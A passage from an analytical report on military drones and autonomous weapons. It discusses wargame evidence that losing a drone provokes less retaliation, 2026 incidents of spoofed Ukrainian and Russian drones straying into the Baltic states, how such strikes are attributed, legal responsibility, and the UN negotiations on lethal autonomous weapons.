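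If goals matter more, a force's owner has some control over the danger, because it writes the goals. An intruder who could rewrite those goals would have that control too.

### When the only loss is a machine

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses the two incidents to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that a government retaliates less after losing a machine than after losing people, because it is less angry and sees less need to weaken the attacker.

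He tested this with 28 players with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four of the teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. For the other three, it was a plane whose four crew members died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and a colonel on one of them said that "the gloves are off". None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force. One player summed up a team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." Another team discussed the need to respond but worried about starting a war.

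Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss as luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that all three would be teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who recommended milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore don't explain the whole difference.

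All of this evidence concerns American or mainly American military personnel responding to a single loss. Elected leaders might worry more about public opinion. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. Katunia destroyed the aircraft with a missile, whereas a hacker might bring one down without the owner being sure it was attacked. That uncertainty probably makes immediate retaliation less likely, though it could lead an owner to blame an enemy for an ordinary fault.

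Restraint after an attack may encourage more attacks. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that the drones' owner may also use force more readily because it seems less risky. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

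Whether drones make serious fighting less common depends on how many more clashes they cause. Suppose two rivals would have two clashes over crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 30% chance of leading to serious fighting, for an average of 0.6 serious fights. If they used drones instead and each clash had a 3% chance, ten clashes would lead to an average of 0.3 serious fights, but thirty would lead to 0.9. The experiments support the claim that each clash is less dangerous with drones, but nobody has measured how many extra clashes there would be.

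The risk of escalation also depends on which system the cyber attack disables. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens a nuclear strike if the government judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is on the way. A cyber attack on the radar or communications of a state with such a law could look like the start of that attack, even if it killed nobody. The risk is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, because a hacker trying to stop drones could disable part of the nuclear warning system by mistake.

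Disabling an autonomous weapon is most likely to calm a crisis if the weapon fails harmlessly, for example by falling into the sea. If the target diverts it into a town, a third country or its owner's barracks, people may die, and the owner will have the same reasons to retaliate as the teams that lost a crew.

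## Diverted weapons, third countries and the rules that apply

In 2026, attack drones from the war in Ukraine repeatedly strayed into countries outside the war. Most of those that entered the Baltic states were Ukrainian, and Lithuania accuses Russia of sending them there with false navigation signals. There is no public evidence that any of these drones chose its own target, but an autonomous weapon that navigates by satellite could go astray in the same way.

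### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

On 7 May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that the depot was empty but the strike still led to a senior resignation in Latvia. A Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another drone over Estonia. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, calls this the first time an allied jet destroyed a drone that was probably Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, to shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament. The city had not had such an alert since 2022.

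Lithuania's explanation, given the following week, was that transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Lithuania and Poland, broadcast counterfeit satellite signals that take over the drones' navigation. It counted 36 of these transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, and put their range at 450 km.

That reach probably doesn't apply to most drones, which fly too low to receive a signal from so far over the horizon. A common rule of thumb gives the greatest distance in kilometres, with heights in metres:

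- distance = 4.12 × (√height of transmitter + √height of receiver)

A transmitter on a 30-metre mast can reach an airliner flying at nearly 11 km from 450 km away. It can reach a drone flying at 1,000 metres from only about 150 km away, and one at 100 metres from about 65 km. Estonia is more than 300 km from the Kaliningrad region, so a drone there would have to fly at about 4.5 km or higher to receive the signals directly. Lithuania's account is therefore more convincing for drones over Lithuania than for the one over Estonia, which may have been affected by other Russian transmitters or strayed for another reason.

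NATO condemned each strike and sent up jets but did not threaten to retaliate. No member invoked Article 5 of the alliance's treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

By contrast, Russia launched the drone that hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, on 29 May and wounded two people. Romania's foreign minister said that the strike could justify emergency consultations under Article 4. The strike can be explained without spoofing, since Russia regularly attacks Ukrainian ports just across the Danube from Romania.

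On 15 September NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. It was a Russian Gerbera carrying an explosive device. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026), President Gitanas Nausėda said preliminary information indicated that Russia had sent it to attack Ukraine and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course. His explanation is more credible because Lithuania supports Ukraine and had little to gain from blaming Ukraine's defences.

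At least four drones entered Baltic airspace on the night of 10 November, while Ukraine was attacking north-west Russia, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but nobody in the Baltic states was hurt. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes the attempts, which took place over Lithuania that night.

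Russia has also made accusations, linking a drone alarm in Kaliningrad on 21 November to Lithuania (Zoria, 2026, *Russia tied its Kaliningrad drone scare to Lithuania*). Lithuanian officials replied that widely shared photographs of the supposed fires came from Iran, and that nothing confirmed any explosions in the region.

### Does Russia mean to send them there?

Livingstone reports that the interference rises sharply whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. The timing doesn't show whether Russia is trying to divert them into NATO countries, because Russia would switch on its transmitters during a raid whether it wanted to divert the drones or only to protect its refineries and ports.

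The direction of the false signals would be better evidence. A drone flying north towards a Russian port on the Baltic has Russia to its east and the Baltic states to its west. False signals could protect the port by pushing the drone either way. If they pushed drones west in raid after raid, Russia would at least be choosing to put its neighbours at risk, though its only aim might still be to keep armed drones away from its own towns.

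Spoofing is rarely precise enough to steer a drone onto a particular building, so the Latvian strike may not have been deliberate, even though the drone hit an oil depot while Ukraine was sending drones against Russian oil facilities. The drone may have carried software that recognizes fuel tanks and found some in the wrong country, but nobody has shown that it did. It could also have hit the depot by chance, and the strike was noticed because a drone that hits a depot attracts much more attention than one that falls in a forest.

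Russia most likely spoofs mainly to protect its own territory and accepts that some of the drones will end up in NATO countries. This explanation fits the limited precision of spoofing, and Russia has little reason to stop, since each incident embarrasses Ukraine in front of its allies. Proof of a more deliberate policy would have to come from the signals or from inside the Russian armed forces.

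### Why the wreckage may not show the cause

In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target. Investigators could identify the missile from its fragments, but if a drone has been diverted, they may identify its type and owner without learning why it came down where it did.

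Sometimes there is no drone to examine. On 13 September an object from the direction of Belarus crossed Lithuania into Kaliningrad. In Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says drone likely crossed airspace into Kaliningrad* (2026), the head of Lithuania's crisis centre, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, says it was most likely a drone, but that it is very hard to be definite without the object. Radar showed only a moving point and its speed, altitude and position. The object covered 60 to 70 km in about 20 minutes, or roughly 180 to 210 km/h, which is normal for a propeller-driven attack drone but doesn't show who launched it. Vitkauskas did not rule out smugglers.

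Even an intact memory chip can leave room for doubt:

| Cause of the strike | What the drone's memory might contain | What could leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's choice | A mission file with the coordinates of the place it hit | An intruder who altered the file before launch |
| Malfunction | Impossible readings from one part | Sabotage of that part |
| Jamming | Loss of the satellite signal, then a growing error | A broken receiver |
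| Spoofing | An apparently normal flight to the ordered place | A faulty receiver that calculates the wrong position |
| Seizure | An order in the correct format | An order that the owner sent and now denies |

An autonomous weapon may also reach the right area and then attack the wrong object. The cause could be poor software, an adversarial input or poisoned training data.

Investigators would learn much more by comparing a drone's memory with two outside records, a radar track of its true position and recordings of the navigation signals in the area. If the memory places the drone over a Russian port when radar showed it over Latvia, the difference between the two positions is its navigation error. The recordings can show whether counterfeit signals were present. If several drones from the same raid calculated the same false position, separate malfunctions would be a very unlikely explanation.

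Each government also has a reason to prefer one explanation. Ukraine would rather blame Russian spoofing than its own equipment, whether or not the equipment was at fault. Russia could send a drone into a NATO country on purpose and blame Ukrainian electronic warfare. False claims like these become more plausible as real diversions become more common.

International courts can require strong evidence. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The United States had justified the attacks partly by citing a missile strike on a tanker in 1987 and a mine that damaged a warship in 1988. Serial numbers linked other mines in the area to Iran, but the court found this suggestive but not conclusive. It also doubted that anyone could have aimed the missile at that particular tanker from over 100 km away. A state that wanted to use force in response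 to a stray drone would have similar trouble showing that someone had aimed it.

An earlier judgment is more helpful to a country in Lithuania's position. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 was about British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters. The court allowed more use of indirect evidence when the proof lies in territory that only the other state controls. Lithuania can't inspect transmitters in Kaliningrad, but it can measure their signals from its own territory.

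### Who is responsible for a diverted weapon?

International law has no special rule for a weapon that an enemy has interfered with, so lawyers have to apply the general ones. In its negotiating text of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text*, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that states and individuals remain responsible for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This wording could reasonably cover both an owner who launches a weapon and an enemy who diverts it, since each makes a decision about it.

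**The owner** must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Russia and Ukraine. What is feasible depends partly on what the owner knows. After a year of incidents in which spoofing sent drones into a neighbouring country, an owner who still sends drones along the same border has to expect more, even if it might have called the first one unforeseeable. It could change the route, add navigation that doesn't need satellites, set the fuse to arm only near the target or warn the neighbour.

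States can also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to obey the law. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, this excuse fails if the state had accepted the risk of the event. Ukraine's plea therefore weakens with each incident, although its defence against an invasion affects how much other governments want to press the matter.

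**The side that interferes** also has duties. The 1977 protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers disagree about whether jamming or spoofing alone is an act of violence, but there is a good argument that spoofing counts as one if it foreseeably makes a drone explode among civilians. The protocol also requires constant care for civilians in all military operations, so the defender has obligations even if spoofing is not an attack.

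This does not make it unlawful to jam drones over a city, even though a jammed drone may then strike at random. The attacker created the danger, and the defender is trying to protect the people below, as it is when it shoots down a drone and the debris kills someone. The defender's responsibility grows with its control over where the weapon goes. If it only defeats the weapon, most of the blame stays with the owner. If it diverts the weapon towards a town, it shares the blame. If it seizes the weapon and orders a strike, it is using the weapon as its own, and the owner is at most at fault for protecting the weapon badly.

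Latvia has a different kind of claim because it is not fighting in the war. It could complain that a foreign weapon violated its territory, and hold Ukraine responsible for the drone and Russia for the spoofing. Under the 2001 articles, one state's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. Russia's intentions would matter much less here than in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would normally have to prove that a commander meant to hit civilians or knew that civilians would be hit.

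International radio rules give Latvia little extra help. Under the treaty of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, states are free to run military transmitters and need only prevent harmful interference as far as possible.

### What the rules require on hacking

In 2019 the countries at the UN talks adopted 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires such weapons should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", along with physical security and the risk that terrorists could obtain the weapons. The principles are not binding, and a state could follow this one by considering the risks and then accepting them.

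The December 2025 text does not mention hacking, spoofing or cyber security at all. Several of its measures would still help, such as limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate. But the drafters seem to have had malfunctions and careless users in mind more than enemies:

- States should restrict a weapon to a defined perimeter. A spoofed weapon can cross the boundary while its own computer places it inside.
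- States should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. An intruder who changes the mission is a human intervening.
- States should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. Only the first option needs a recall link.
- States must investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. They don't have to share the results with the country where the weapon landed.

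The text changed considerably over the following months. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026 and two draft reports before the final one. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defended those provisions. Traceability could help with attribution if it meant that weapons had to record their orders and positions. The ICRC also wanted states to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That would reduce the harm from a diversion, because a weapon that attacked only tanks would find few targets in a Latvian town.

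The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and delegates' statements give some reason for the question. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also expresses disappointment but describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

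According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that whether a system fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. A drone that normally has a pilot but can search for its own target after losing contact would therefore seem to qualify. Its owner could not avoid the rules by saying that enemy jamming had triggered the autonomous mode.

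The review conference in November did not turn the report into law. The countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to American and Russian opposition. The conference decides by consensus, so either country could have blocked the proposal alone. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control.

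The most detailed requirements are national. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, now due for an update, requires designers to provide cyber security and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm an unauthorized person could do with the weapon. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. If a drone is designed to attack only targets that a person has selected, the directive also forbids it to choose its own after losing contact. A Shahed that starts to search for a target when its link fails would break that rule.

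The directive governs only American forces, and its geographic limit has the same weakness as the UN text's perimeter if the weapon relies on satellite navigation alone. It is still a better model on this subject than anything the UN talks have published, because it requires designers and testers to plan for enemy interference.

### Hotlines and shared evidence

In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for dangerous encounters at sea and arranged regular meetings to discuss them. A similar agreement for drones could include a hotline for reporting that a drone had left its course.

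Such a warning would have to come very quickly. Vilnius is about 30 km from Belarus, and a drone flying at 200 km/h covers that distance in nine minutes. Nausėda said after the September incident that Lithuania needs to detect drones while they are still over neighbouring countries. The drone's owner may not be able to give a warning, because it may not know that the drone has strayed.

Warnings from countries along the route could be more useful. In September 2025 Belarus told Poland that drones were heading towards it, and Poland's military chief acknowledged that this had helped. Belarus said that electronic warfare had led the drones astray, while Poland concluded that Russia had sent them deliberately. A warning can therefore help even if the recipient doesn't believe the explanation that comes with it.

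The explanation matters more when a government is deciding whether to retaliate, but a hotline is much less useful then because the explanation may not be believed. Russia would say that a drone had strayed whether or not it had. An owner could make its message more believable by giving the other country something it can check or use, such as permission to shoot the drone down or the drone's self-destruct signal. Few owners would hand over that signal if it also worked on their other drones.

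Shared evidence would help more with attribution, but owners have good reasons to withhold it. If Ukraine published the memory of a diverted drone, Russia could study how the drone navigates. Türkiye said on the record in September that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers probably agree. An international commission to investigate violations of the laws of war already exists under the 1977 protocol, but it needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

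The Baltic states, Finland and Ukraine don't need Russia's consent to combine their own records. Ukraine could show a drone's memory to a few allied specialists, who would compare it with radar tracks and signal recordings and publish only the difference between the drone's true position and the one it calculated. Russia would learn little from that number about how the drone works. After a year of raids, the specialists would also have enough of these numbers to see which way the false signals push the drones, and so whether Russia is choosing to send them west.
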